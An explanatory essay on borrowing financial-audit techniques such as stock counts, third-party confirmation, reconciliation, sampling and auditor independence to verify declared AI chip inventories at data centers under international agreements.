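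Chip inspectors would need the same kind of help, but the people who know most about a server usually work for companies that make or sell it. A manufacturer's engineer may be reluctant to accuse a large customer, just as the subsidiary that certified Allied's oil was reluctant to accuse Allied. Inspection agencies could train their own staff or hire engineers from firms that don't sell to the operator. If they need the manufacturer's help, they should ask for someone from a different office who has no stake in the operator's account.

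An agency can also measure its specialists' skill, which auditors seldom do, by mixing 30 replicas with real servers and counting how many the specialists find. If they find 27, r is about 90 percent, and the inspector needs about 82 checks instead of 74. A government trying to deceive inspectors could build better replicas than the trial used, so the result is probably an upper limit on r.

### Asking outsiders about the records

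Even if every counted chip is genuine, the register may be wrong because the operator left others off it. To test the records, auditors use confirmation, a written answer that an outside party sends directly to the auditor. The current American rules are in the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025. The auditor has to choose the items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies, so that the company can't intercept or alter them. The auditor should send each request to someone who knows the facts, and consider whether that person has a reason to mislead.

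A request can state a figure and ask whether it is right, or leave a blank for the other party to fill in. The PCAOB says that blank forms may give more reliable evidence, but that fewer people may answer them. A blank form can also help an inspector find servers that an operator left off its list. Supermicro could honestly confirm that it delivered the 1,900 servers on the list even if it had delivered more, but if the inspector asks for the serial number of every server delivered to that operator, the reply may include the unlisted ones.

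Some auditors send requests that need an answer only if the recipient disagrees, but silence is weak evidence, and the PCAOB doesn't accept these requests as enough on their own. If somebody fails to answer an ordinary request, the auditor follows up and then looks for other evidence, such as shipping documents. An answer given only by phone doesn't count. The auditor should be suspicious of a reply that comes from an unexpected address, lacks a signature, or shows no sign of the original request. If an outside service carries the messages, the auditor must check whether the company could override the service's controls.

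In a Federal Register notice (2023), the PCAOB reported both continuing problems with auditors' use of confirmation and enforcement actions over matters such as auditors failing to keep control of the confirmation process.

Russell Wasendorf, who ran the futures broker Peregrine Financial Group in Iowa, faked replies even to confirmation requests that the auditor had mailed personally. He confessed in 2012 that he had put a post office box address on forged bank statements. Auditors and regulators sent requests to that address, believing it was the bank's, and he filled in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and mailed them back. More than $200 million of customers' money was missing. The replies came from the address the auditors had used, so checking for an unexpected address would not have helped. The auditors needed to find the bank's address without relying on the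 company's papers. The fraud collapsed as the industry's regulator was moving to electronic confirmation through a service with its own connections to banks.

A chip inspector could write to several kinds of company:

| Whom to ask | What they should know | What they usually can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Each accelerator's serial number and first buyer, often a server builder | Who has the chip now |
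| Server builder | Which accelerators are in each server, who bought it, and any repairs it made | Whether the buyer has resold it |
| Landlord | The racks and power a tenant rents, and who has entered the hall | What is inside the cases |
| Cloud host | Which servers it keeps for a customer or rents to it | What the customer keeps elsewhere |

### Chips in somebody else's building

When goods in an outside warehouse are a large part of a company's assets, the PCAOB's AS 2510 requires the auditor to carry out at least one of four procedures in addition to getting written confirmation from the warehouse. The auditor can observe a count, test how the company vetted the warehouse, or obtain an independent accountant's report on the warehouse's controls. Instead of obtaining that report, the auditor can do other work at the warehouse to establish that its information is reliable. If the company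 has borrowed against the goods, the auditor can also ask the lenders which goods the company pledged.

All four would work at a rented data center. If an operator keeps 2,000 servers in a landlord's hall, the inspector could ask how the operator vetted the landlord and read an independent report on how the landlord controls access and equipment removals. If the landlord lets tenants remove servers without recording it, its statements about what is in the hall are weak evidence. The inspector should still count the servers, since a landlord may know that its tenant fills 500 racks without knowing what is in them.

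The question to lenders may be especially useful because some operators borrow against their accelerators, and a lender wants a detailed list of what it could seize. If the operator pledged 2,300 servers but declared 2,000, the difference needs an explanation. The inspector should also compare serial numbers across different lenders' lists, which Allied's lenders never did with their certificates. A mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that hidden servers exist, because the operator may have deceived the lender instead.

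With a cloud host, the inspector has to establish who owns and who controls the machines. The host and its customer might both declare the same servers, or neither might declare them because each assumes the other has. Inspectors could avoid both errors by requiring the host to declare its hardware and the customer to declare what it rents, then matching the two declarations.

### Reconciling stock with suppliers' records

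Outside records are most useful when the inspector combines them in a stock reconciliation:

closing stock = opening stock + deliveries − disposals

Suppose inspectors counted 8,000 servers at the start of the year. The operator's closing register lists 9,600, and a count finds all of them. The operator's records agree perfectly, but the inspector also asks the server builders about deliveries and the recycling companies about disposals:

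| | Operator's records | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Deliveries | 1,900 | 2,200 |
| Disposals | 300 | 240 |
| Expected closing stock | 9,600 | 9,960 |

The difference is 360 servers, or 2,880 accelerators at eight to a server. The builders delivered 300 of these servers, but the operator never registered them. The operator claims to have scrapped the other 60, but no recycler has confirmed it. The count would have missed both groups if the servers were in another building.

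The inspector can now ask about specific serial numbers. Some of the 300 may have been on a ship at the end of the year, and the operator may have sent others back on arrival. If shipping papers show that 40 arrived in January, the gap falls to 320. The operator should have to account for the rest one by one, because a general explanation about late paperwork could explain a gap of almost any size.

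Repairs need a separate reconciliation because an operator can replace accelerators without replacing the servers that hold them. If half a percent of accelerators fail each year, the 76,800 in this hall would need 384 replacements a year. An operator could claim that working chips had failed, receive new ones, and keep both. To prevent this, the inspector should match each replacement to a failed chip that the manufacturer has received or that an inspector has seen destroyed.

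The calculation also depends on the opening figure. If the operator hid 500 servers from the first count, they will be missing from every later reconciliation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly describes establishing where chips are at the outset and monitoring them from then on, and warns that physical inspections depend on preventing chip smuggling. Second-hand purchases are another gap, because the server builder knows only the first buyer. If several operators have to report, inspectors can compare their reports, since one operator's sale should appear as another's purchase.

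### When the outsiders are lying too

A third party's reply to an auditor can be authentic and still be false. At Crazy Eddie, a supplier agreed to put a later date on its invoices, and an auditor who asked that supplier about the debt might have received a genuine letter repeating the false date. At McKesson & Robbins, the suppliers that confirmed the stock were fictitious. Confirmation works when the other party is real, knows the facts and has no reason to help the company cheat.

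A government can make that condition very hard to meet. Baker and colleagues consider a case in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users all collude for a government. They treat suppliers' records and financial audits, which check whether an organisation's cash flows add up, only as supplements to stronger methods. They accept that an operator could forge documents, but argue that whistleblower programs would make this harder. Each additional company in a scheme adds people who might talk, although employees under an authoritarian government may have good reason not to.

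Inspectors can improve their chances by asking companies outside that government's reach. Many servers contain parts from several countries, so a foreign memory maker's sales records might show that a builder bought enough memory for 12,000 servers when it reported making 10,000. Inspectors would have to allow for spare parts and unsold stock, but 2,000 extra servers would be hard to explain that way.

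If a country makes its own accelerators, the maker's cryptographic identity check may be no more trustworthy than its letters. A maker that controls the root certificate can issue valid certificates for fake accelerators. It can also make chips that never appear in its sales records. The inspector could still open cases and time workloads to help test whether declared chips are real. To find undeclared chips, the inspector would need evidence from the factory itself, such as its purchases of foreign materials and equipment, because the sales records would come from the government under inspection.

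## What studies show about the reliability of inventory audits

Nobody knows how often auditors miss fake inventory. To measure this, researchers would need to know the true stock of a group of companies, some of which were cheating, and the auditors would have to be unaware of the test. Researchers have mostly measured easier things, such as how known frauds came to light, how thoroughly auditors worked, and how accurately people count cattle. Most of the errors in these studies were honest mistakes or thefts by employees, whereas a chip inspector has to worry about deliberate deception by the operator.

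### How frauds come to light

The largest regular survey is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Each respondent described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025 in which somebody defrauded their own employer. The survey produced 2,402 usable cases. Tips first exposed 43 percent of the frauds, internal auditors 15 percent and management reviews 13 percent. External auditors first detected only about 2 percent, although 83 percent of the victims had external audits.

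That doesn't mean external auditors miss 98 percent of frauds. The median loss was $104,000, which is too small for many audits to pick up, and 13 percent of the cases involved false expense claims. The frauds that external auditors found first were larger, with a median loss of more than $300,000. In other cases, a tip may have arrived before the auditors did. External auditors also made up only 2 percent of the respondents, so the survey may have missed some frauds they found.

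A survey of known frauds can't give a miss rate, because it leaves out the frauds nobody found. Suppose 1,000 frauds come to light, and external auditors were the first to spot 20 of them. If 40 of the 1,000 were the kind an audit should catch, the auditors caught half of that kind. But if another 360 of that kind never came to light, the auditors caught 20 of 400, or 5 percent. The survey's figure would be 2 percent in both cases.

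The figure for tips is encouraging for treaty proposals that rely on whistleblowers, especially because 55 percent of the tips came from employees. But the survey covers only frauds against the employer, so employees who reported them were usually helping the organization. Someone who reports hidden chips at a state-run data center exposes the organization, so tips are likely to reveal a smaller share of chip violations than of ordinary frauds.

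The survey also seems to support unannounced inspections. Frauds lasted a median of eight months at organizations that used surprise audits and 16 months at those that didn't, the largest difference for any of the 18 precautions ACFE studied. The median loss was also half as large with surprise audits. But the survey can't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of being better run, because organizations that use surprise audits tend to take other precautions too. Only 16 percent of organizations with fewer than 100 employees used surprise audits, compared with 52 percent of larger ones, and the small organizations were also less likely to have each of the other 17 precautions.

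### How often inventory is involved

Theft or misuse of non-cash assets, which include inventory, occurred in 23 percent of the ACFE cases. The share was higher in manufacturing (41 percent) and retail (39 percent). False financial statements, which include those that report invented inventory, appeared in only 6 percent of all cases, but their median size was $1 million, compared with $75,000 for theft or misuse of non-cash assets.

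Chip smuggling resembles the thefts more than the false accounts. The register was correct at first, but someone then removed the chips and left the entries in place. A book-to-floor test can catch either kind of fraud. Purchase records are less useful for detecting theft, because the purchases really happened.

COSO, a group of accounting and finance associations, sponsored the best-known study of false accounts at listed American companies, which covers 347 alleged frauds from SEC cases between 1998 and 2007. About 60 percent of the cases involved revenue, and about half involved overstated assets, of which inventory is only one kind. The SEC named the chief executive or the finance chief in 89 percent of the cases.

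That last figure matters most for chip inspectors, because it suggests that the people who sign a false declaration often know about it. Senior people also seem to be harder to catch. In the ACFE survey, frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with eight months for those by ordinary employees. The COSO study is weak evidence of how common such frauds are, because the SEC brings cases only where it suspects wrongdoing and thinks it has the evidence.

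### What regulators find in auditors' files

Regulators inspect a selection of audits each year and publish the faults they find. The UK regulator's latest review, FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), reports that inspectors found faults in the inventory work in 26 percent of the audits where they looked at it, down from 48 percent a year earlier.

The improvement may not be real. The percentages and the number of findings imply that the FRC looked at inventory in roughly two dozen audits each year. If auditors had done equally good work in both years, a fall at least this large would happen by chance about one time in ten. The FRC also chooses audits partly by risk and warns against extrapolating from its results to all of a firm's audits.

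The FRC's *Key findings and good practice* (2025), which covers the two previous rounds of inspections at the 12 largest audit firms, sorts the serious inventory findings into three groups. Two concern the cost and value of the goods, which hardly matter to a chip inspector. The third concerns companies' own controls for making sure that recorded goods exist. Auditors had tested these controls too little and hadn't properly evaluated the differences companies found when they compared their running records with the stock on the shelves. An inspector who relied on an operator's cycle counts (regular counts of part of the stock) could easily make the same mistakes.

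The 2026 review describes similar problems. A team at the firm Forvis Mazars didn't have enough evidence that a client's store inventory existed. It hadn't kept the output of the counts it attended or properly assessed the differences they revealed. A team at another firm, BDO, did too little to check that consignment goods, which one company holds for another, existed. A second BDO team, which led the audit of a group of companies, didn't sufficiently challenge how the auditors of one part of the group had approached the counting.

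These faults are not technically difficult to avoid. Crazy Eddie's auditors reportedly failed to keep copies of count records almost 40 years ago. According to the FRC, common causes of poor audit work include relying too much on the previous year's work, paying too little attention to areas that seem routine, and looking for evidence that confirms existing beliefs. A chip inspector on a tenth visit to a data center that has always passed would be prone to all three. The better teams in the FRC's 2025 report attended many sites, took large samples, and involved senior staff in checking that the goods existed.

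American inspections have found inventory problems too. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* describes significant deficiencies in nine of the 27 Grant Thornton audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025, with inventory among the main areas. The Big Four did much better, and their overall deficiency rate fell sharply between 2024 and 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the probability of such a drop happening by chance at one in 14,000. Either the audits got better, or the PCAOB changed how it inspects them or how strict it is.

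An agency that inspects data centers could face the same problem. If the share of sites passing rose from 80 to 95 percent, operators might be complying more, or inspectors might be opening fewer cases. To tell the difference, the agency would need to repeat some tests exactly the same way each year.

*PCAOB Inspection Reports*, by the Center for Audit Quality, an American industry body, explains that a serious deficiency usually means the auditor didn't gather enough evidence. The inventory figure may still be right. Only one of the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. However, the industry has an interest in making this point, and a company restates its accounts only if somebody finds the error. Regulators mostly work from the auditors' files, long after the goods have moved, so they can't recount the stock, and even a complete file with signed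 count sheets and photographs could describe fake goods.

Internal reviews seem to be a poor substitute for outside inspection. BDO's internal reviewers put 89 percent of the audits they examined in 2025 in their top category, which includes audits that need limited improvements. The FRC gave a similar rating to only seven of the 14 BDO audits it inspected. The samples differed, and the FRC warns against comparing the results directly. Still, the gap is wide enough that a chip inspection agency should have outsiders review its work.

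### How accurately people count

Honest counting can be very accurate. At a cattle feedlot and a sheep ranch, researchers compared the usual manual counts with software counts of the animals in drone photographs. The drone method cut the error rate from 0.15 percent to 0.03 percent and the time from 681 hours to 19, though the researchers extrapolated some of the time figures from a sample.

In a hall of 10,000 servers, those rates would mean 15 errors with the manual method and three with the drone. Either method would be accurate enough to reveal 100 missing servers, so accidental miscounting is unlikely to be a chip inspector's main problem, but it could still cause false alarms. If inspectors misread labels 0.15 percent of the time, a sample of 74 would have about a 10 percent chance of including at least one misreading. They should reread a label before reporting a mismatch.

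The time saving may carry over to data centers, where a camera on a trolley could photograph every label in an aisle. But the cattle were in plain view, and the researchers point out that drones would need infrared or other scanners to find out what is inside warehouse boxes. They also had to watch for shadows, which the software would probably have counted as cattle at certain times of day. The shadows occurred naturally, so the study can't show how the method would cope with deliberate deception, such as replicas.

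In the feedlot's manual counts, the cowboys sometimes asked for a recount when their figure didn't match the computer's, because a wrong count reflected badly on them. Recounting only after a mismatch misses errors that make the count agree with a wrong computer figure. For example, if the computer lists 200 cattle in a pen that holds 198, and a cowboy miscounts them as 200, nobody recounts. Inspectors in a data hall should therefore choose some racks for a recount at random, including racks where the first count matched the register.

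### Whether the statistics hold up in practice

Monetary-unit sampling gives an upper limit on the error in an account, at a stated confidence level. Statisticians have tested this limit by drawing thousands of simulated samples from accounts whose errors they already knew. In these simulations, the true error stayed below the usual limit, called the Stringer bound, at least as often as the confidence level requires, although nobody has proved that it always will.

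The limit is more cautious than it needs to be mainly because some items are only partly false. If just over 5,000 of the declared 100,000 H100-equivalents are missing, 60 checks produce a limit that is too low only when every sampled server is full. The chance of that is 4.6 percent if all the missing chips come from completely empty servers, which is close to the 5 percent that 95 percent confidence allows. If they come from half-empty servers, twice as many servers are faulty, and the chance drops to about 0.2 percent. The limit therefore adds almost no extra caution against an operator who cheats by emptying whole servers, but it holds an honest operator with a few loose accelerators to a stricter test than the stated 95 percent suggests.

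The simulations also assume that the auditor selects items at random, recognises every error and draws the right conclusion. Experiments with people are less reassuring. Hall, Hunton and Pierce reported in 2000 that an item's appearance and position can influence whether people choose it when they select haphazardly. A larger haphazard sample doesn't remove that bias.

Auditors may also fail to account fully for the errors they find. Burgstahler and Jiambalvo found in 1986 that auditors were often unwilling to project an error to the rest of the population if it looked like an isolated case. If one of the 60 sampled servers is missing, an inspector who treats it as an isolated case records a shortage of eight H100-equivalents, whereas projecting the error to the population gives a best estimate of about 1,667.

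Honest operators will often have a good explanation for a missing server, which makes this habit hard to break. The operator can show that the missing server went for repair, but that doesn't explain the servers outside the sample. An inspection agency could require its staff to project every error first and adjust the result only if the operator proves that the cause couldn't have affected any other server. These experiments used ordinary accounting errors, so they can't show how often inspectors would excuse a deliberate one, for which the operator would have prepared a better explanation.

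### No published trial of chip inspection

Nobody appears to have published a field trial in which inspectors checked a data center whose contents the organisers knew. The inspections in the Supermicro case weren't experiments, and Tee and Happel's fingerprinting test covered only a small part of an inspection.

An agency could extend the planted-replica test for specialists to a whole inspection. With a cooperative operator's permission, one team could plant replicas and leave real servers off the register, and a second team could inspect the hall without knowing what the first had done. The organisers could calculate the miss rate directly, which nobody can do with company frauds. They should include some halls with no planted errors, because otherwise an inspector who called everything suspicious would get a perfect score.

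The trial would need a fair number of fakes from several builders. If inspectors examined 20 fakes and recognised every one, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show a miss rate below 5 percent, they would have to examine 59 without missing any.

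## Independence, access and the response to a failed count

A field trial could show whether inspectors can recognise a fake server, but not whether they would report one at a real site. They might depend on the operator for their next contract, a guard might turn them away, or they might accept a plausible excuse. Auditing has rules for each of these situations, and most of them rely on someone who can punish the company or the auditor.

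### Who pays the auditor

A company pays the firm that audits it, so an auditor who reports bad news risks losing a client. US law tries to limit this problem at listed companies. An audit committee of independent board members, rather than the managers who wrote the accounts, chooses, pays and oversees the auditor, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. Somebody who worked on the audit can't become the client's chief executive or finance chief within a year. The statute, *15 USC 78j1*, forbids auditors to sell bookkeeping to an audit client, since they would be checking their own work. SEC rules require the senior partners on an audit to step aside after five or seven years, depending on their role.

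An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such rules may not be enough if the client still chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat required polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. It barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could decertify dishonest auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' readings with independent measurements taken at the same places. At plants under the ordinary rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported pollution within the limit. These plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, less than a proper audit would usually have cost, so some auditors probably hadn't taken all the readings.

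The experiment changed four things for a random half of the 473 plants. These plants had to use a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of the work. A technical agency made unannounced visits and repeated a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. False passes fell by 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. Duflo and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the four changes.

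A chip inspection agency could copy all four of the Gujarat experiment's changes. If a second team returned unannounced to a random fifth of the sites, an inspector who falsified five reports would have a 67 percent chance of having at least one rechecked. But Gujarat's auditors mainly wanted to keep their clients, so the experiment is weaker evidence about inspectors who face threats from a state, or bribes from a smuggler who can make almost $500,000 on a server.

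Aarne and Grunewald would have importers hire accredited private auditors, which repeats Gujarat's original mistake unless the accrediting body assigns the auditors. A manufacturer that sends its own staff has sales to protect, as Supermicro did. It would be better for a government agency or treaty body to appoint the inspectors, provided the operator doesn't pay them directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists insurers, regulator-run funds and industry levies as possible sources of funding for audits of AI companies, but doesn't recommend one.

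For chips, a levy on sales looks simplest. Aarne and Grunewald's cost estimate works out to $2.50 per chip per year. Even ten times that would be only $200 a year for an eight-chip server that might sell for $500,000. Central funding would also help because a private inspection firm would have few clients. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees may count as a threat to its independence, and *Frontier AI Auditing* expects AI auditors to have trouble staying below that.

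Someone also has to inspect the auditors. The PCAOB inspects audit firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and the law requires it to publish its reports. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* allows the PCAOB to revoke a firm's registration or fine the firm up to $15 million for deliberate or reckless violations.

The PCAOB's independence is now in doubt. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. The blog suggests that this may help explain why the share of inspected Big Four audits with deficiencies fell from 20 to 8 percent in a year. Audit firms can privately contest draft findings, and the board or the SEC may have removed some of them, though the blog describes this as speculation. A chip inspection agency could avoid such suspicion by publishing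 how many findings it dropped after operators objected, and who decided to drop them.

### When the auditor can't see the stock

An auditor who can't see the stock may have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. PCAOB's *AS 3105* describes four possible conclusions, which would work for chips too:

| Auditor's opinion | What it means | Equivalent for a declaration of 10,000 servers |
|---|---|---|
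| Unqualified | The accounts are fair | The declaration is accurate within the agreed tolerance |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for one matter | The declaration is accurate, except for any errors in a hall of 2,000 servers that the inspectors couldn't enter |
| Adverse | The accounts are not fair | The declaration is false |
| Disclaimer | The auditor can't give an opinion | The inspectors can't tell whether the declaration is accurate |

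If the client imposes a restriction that significantly limits the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. The rules are less strict when nobody is to blame. Under PCAOB's *AI 23*, an auditor who couldn't attend a count because of timing, but has obtained enough evidence in other ways, needn't mention the missed count. Chip inspectors should be more careful with this exception, because an operator can stage a power failure or a chemical leak. If a hall is unsafe to enter, inspectors can seal its doors and return later.

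A disclaimer can hurt a listed company because the SEC ordinarily won't accept annual accounts with a disclaimed opinion, and lenders may demand repayment. An auditor's departure can be damaging too. When Supermicro announced in October 2024 that EY had resigned, its shares fell by about a third in a day.

A state-run data center has no shareholders to respond to a failed count, but its operator may need foreign chips. If the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can't complete a check at a foreign company, it can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes American exports to that company harder. Under a policy announced in October 2022, a company could go on the list if its government blocked a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, BIS could move it to the Entity List, which restricts trade far more. That December, BIS took more than 20 Chinese organizations off the Unverified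 List after China allowed checks.

A similar threat got American inspectors into Chinese audit firms. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* requires foreign firms that audit companies traded in America to give American regulators their working papers on request, but China blocked PCAOB inspections for years. In 2020 Congress passed a law to stop American trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row. The PCAOB announced in December 2022 that it had gained full access in mainland China and Hong Kong for the first time.

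These threats seem to have worked because China wanted something that the United States controlled. A state that makes its own accelerators has less to lose, and the main pressure on it would be the possibility that the other parties might leave the treaty.

Treating a refusal as proof of cheating is also risky. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, and cites AS 3105 in support. But a disclaimer under that standard means only that the auditor doesn't know whether the accounts are right. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign attack. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found no stockpiles of banned weapons. To avoid having to guess the motive, a treaty could instead attach consequences to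 the refusal itself, such as a halt to chip deliveries after 30 days.

### Notice, escorts and secrets

An operator with weeks of notice can fill a warehouse with replicas, as Supermicro's customer allegedly did. An inspection agreement could instead release information in stages. The operator might learn a day ahead that a team is coming, which leaves time to arrange passes and escorts. It would learn the chosen hall when the team arrives, and the chosen servers only after handing over the register.

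Wasil and colleagues suggest short-notice visits when a violation is suspected. These visits need limits too, because Harack and colleagues warn that a state could abuse them to inspect a site for unrelated reasons.

Advance notice of an inspection does less harm if the inspectors can see what happened after they gave it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data center and cameras that the inspectors install themselves and point at the chips.

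Escorts are reasonable in a building full of live electrical equipment and other tenants' machines, but they shouldn't decide where the inspectors go. If an escort takes two hours to find the key to a row of racks, the inspector should record the delay and ask for footage of that row, because that is long enough to move several servers.

States have often resisted inspection, and not only to hide violations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how Soviet objections to on-site inspections obstructed arms control during the Cold War. Harack and colleagues write that transparency can conflict with security because inspectors may notice things unrelated to the agreement. Even the location of chips can be sensitive if an army depends on them. Fear of exposing trade secrets is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system.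 Wasil and colleagues add that states may see inspections as a threat to their sovereignty.

Harack and colleagues reply that an inspector at a data center would learn little beyond the building's layout, its hardware and how the hardware is connected, which the inspector is there to check. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections in a much more sensitive field under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Equipment that inspectors don't need to see can also be covered, and states can keep AI hardware away from military sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would limit inspections to the largest clusters, and perhaps to randomly chosen chips or racks.

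These replies are convincing if inspectors only walk down an aisle, but less so if they open servers, which may contain custom hardware. The cabling between racks can also reveal how many accelerators work together, which a competitor would like to know. Covers could hide the cables while leaving the serial numbers visible.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that more sensitive sites might have more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Armed forces may insist on this, but it would keep inspectors out of the places where a state has the most to hide. Some operators will ask to exclude certain racks. If an operator excludes racks holding 1,000 of its 10,000 servers, a perfect result for the other 9,000 provides no information about the excluded servers, so inspectors should report all 1,000 as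 unverified.

Inspectors' records need protection too. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* keeps the PCAOB's inspection material confidential, including in private lawsuits, and a chip agency could similarly publish its conclusions but withhold floor plans. Confidentiality conflicts with sending copies of the count abroad each evening, because the serial numbers and positions would reveal the site's layout. As a compromise, the inspectors could leave the file in a safe that opens only with keys from both sides, and send out a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anybody altered it. The operator could still destroy the safe, but would find it hard to justify doing so.

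### Following one missing server

Suppose inspectors select 60 of an operator's 12,500 servers, under a plan that allows none to be missing, and find 59. The 60th should be third from the bottom in rack 1,406, but the space is empty.

The inspector photographs the space and asks for a signed explanation before the staff have time to agree on a story. The shift manager writes that the server failed on March 3 and went back to its manufacturer. If so, there should be a repair ticket and a shipping record from around that date, and the server should have stopped responding on the operator's network. The operator controls all of this evidence, so the inspector also writes directly to the manufacturer to ask for the serial number of every server it received from this operator in March, without saying which one is missing.

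The manager offers to show the inspector an identical server one shelf up instead of the selected one. Accepting would spoil the sample. In the earlier example with 400 false lines on the register, a sample of 74 includes only about three of them on average. An operator who could swap each of them for a real server would reduce the chance of detection to zero. Drawing the substitute at random wouldn't help, because the operator could keep asking for swaps until the draw landed on a real server. If a selected server is busy with important work, the inspector can instead seal its rack and return to the same server the next day.

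If a selected server can't be inspected and the sampling plan allows no missing servers, an auditor following the PCAOB's AS 2315 would have to look for other evidence, because counting the server as missing would fail the plan. Under a larger plan of 95 checks that allows one missing server, the auditor could count it as missing without looking further. A chip inspector should still pursue it, because otherwise the operator could use the allowance to hide whichever selected server it least wants opened.

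If the builder replies that the server arrived on March 6, the inspector can ask for photographs of it with the case open or inspect it in person. The server exists and only its recorded location was wrong, so the inspector reports a location error rather than a shortage.

The builder might instead have no record of the server. The operator searches again and finds that a recycling company collected it last autumn, and the company confirms this. The mistake looks honest, but the register still overstated the stock, so the inspector has to project the error to the other servers.

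A worse possibility is that the builder has no record and somebody created the repair ticket an hour after the inspector found the empty space. Under AS 2315, auditors consider whether an error came from carelessness, misunderstanding or fraud, because fraud ordinarily has broader implications. The false ticket matters more than the eight missing accelerators because the same staff may have written the register, the movement log and the explanations for other discrepancies. The inspector has to recheck every finding that relied on them. Projecting one missing server across the stock would greatly understate the problem.

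Auditors also have to reconsider their plans when a sample contradicts their assumptions. After the recycling mistake, the inspector could ask recyclers about all of the year's disposals and draw a second sample, whose size and pass mark the agreement had fixed in advance. After the false ticket, the inspector should ask for a full count, open many more cases, and send teams to the operator's other sites that day, before anyone there can prepare.

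The operator should have a chance to answer before the report is final. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends letting companies correct factual errors in draft findings and recording their objections, without letting them unduly influence the conclusions. If the inspectors suspect fraud, they should secure copies of the evidence before sharing a draft, because the draft would show the operator what to destroy. The final report should list every selected server that the inspectors couldn't examine, with the explanation they received and how they tested it.

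### Does the precedent depend on cooperation?

The main argument for copying auditors is that they already have routines for locked storerooms, late replies and missing stock, problems accountants have dealt with for more than 80 years. Audit firms employ many people who know how to collect evidence and challenge excuses, and a new inspection agency could hire some of them and train them to inspect servers. The verification literature covers these problems in less depth. Wasil and colleagues, for instance, leave the handling of disputes and the response to violations to future research.

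The main argument against using auditing as a precedent is that it relies on a mostly cooperative client and on courts that punish lying. *Frontier AI Auditing* recognises in its four levels of assurance that a client may not cooperate. At the second level, auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The fourth level borrows from arms control and is meant to withstand determined and well-funded cheats. It adds regular unannounced inspections, several independent teams and destructive tests on samples of hardware. In January 2026, the paper considered this level not yet feasible.

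The Gujarat experiment illustrates the second problem. Plants there cut their pollution once auditors reported more honestly, but most of the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties from the regulator. Without the threat of punishment, more accurate reports might have changed very little.

These objections matter less where an operator rents space from a commercial landlord in a country that prosecutes smugglers, such as Taiwan. An inspection there would be fairly close to an ordinary audit. Staff at a military data center are more likely to face punishment for telling a foreign inspector the truth than for lying.
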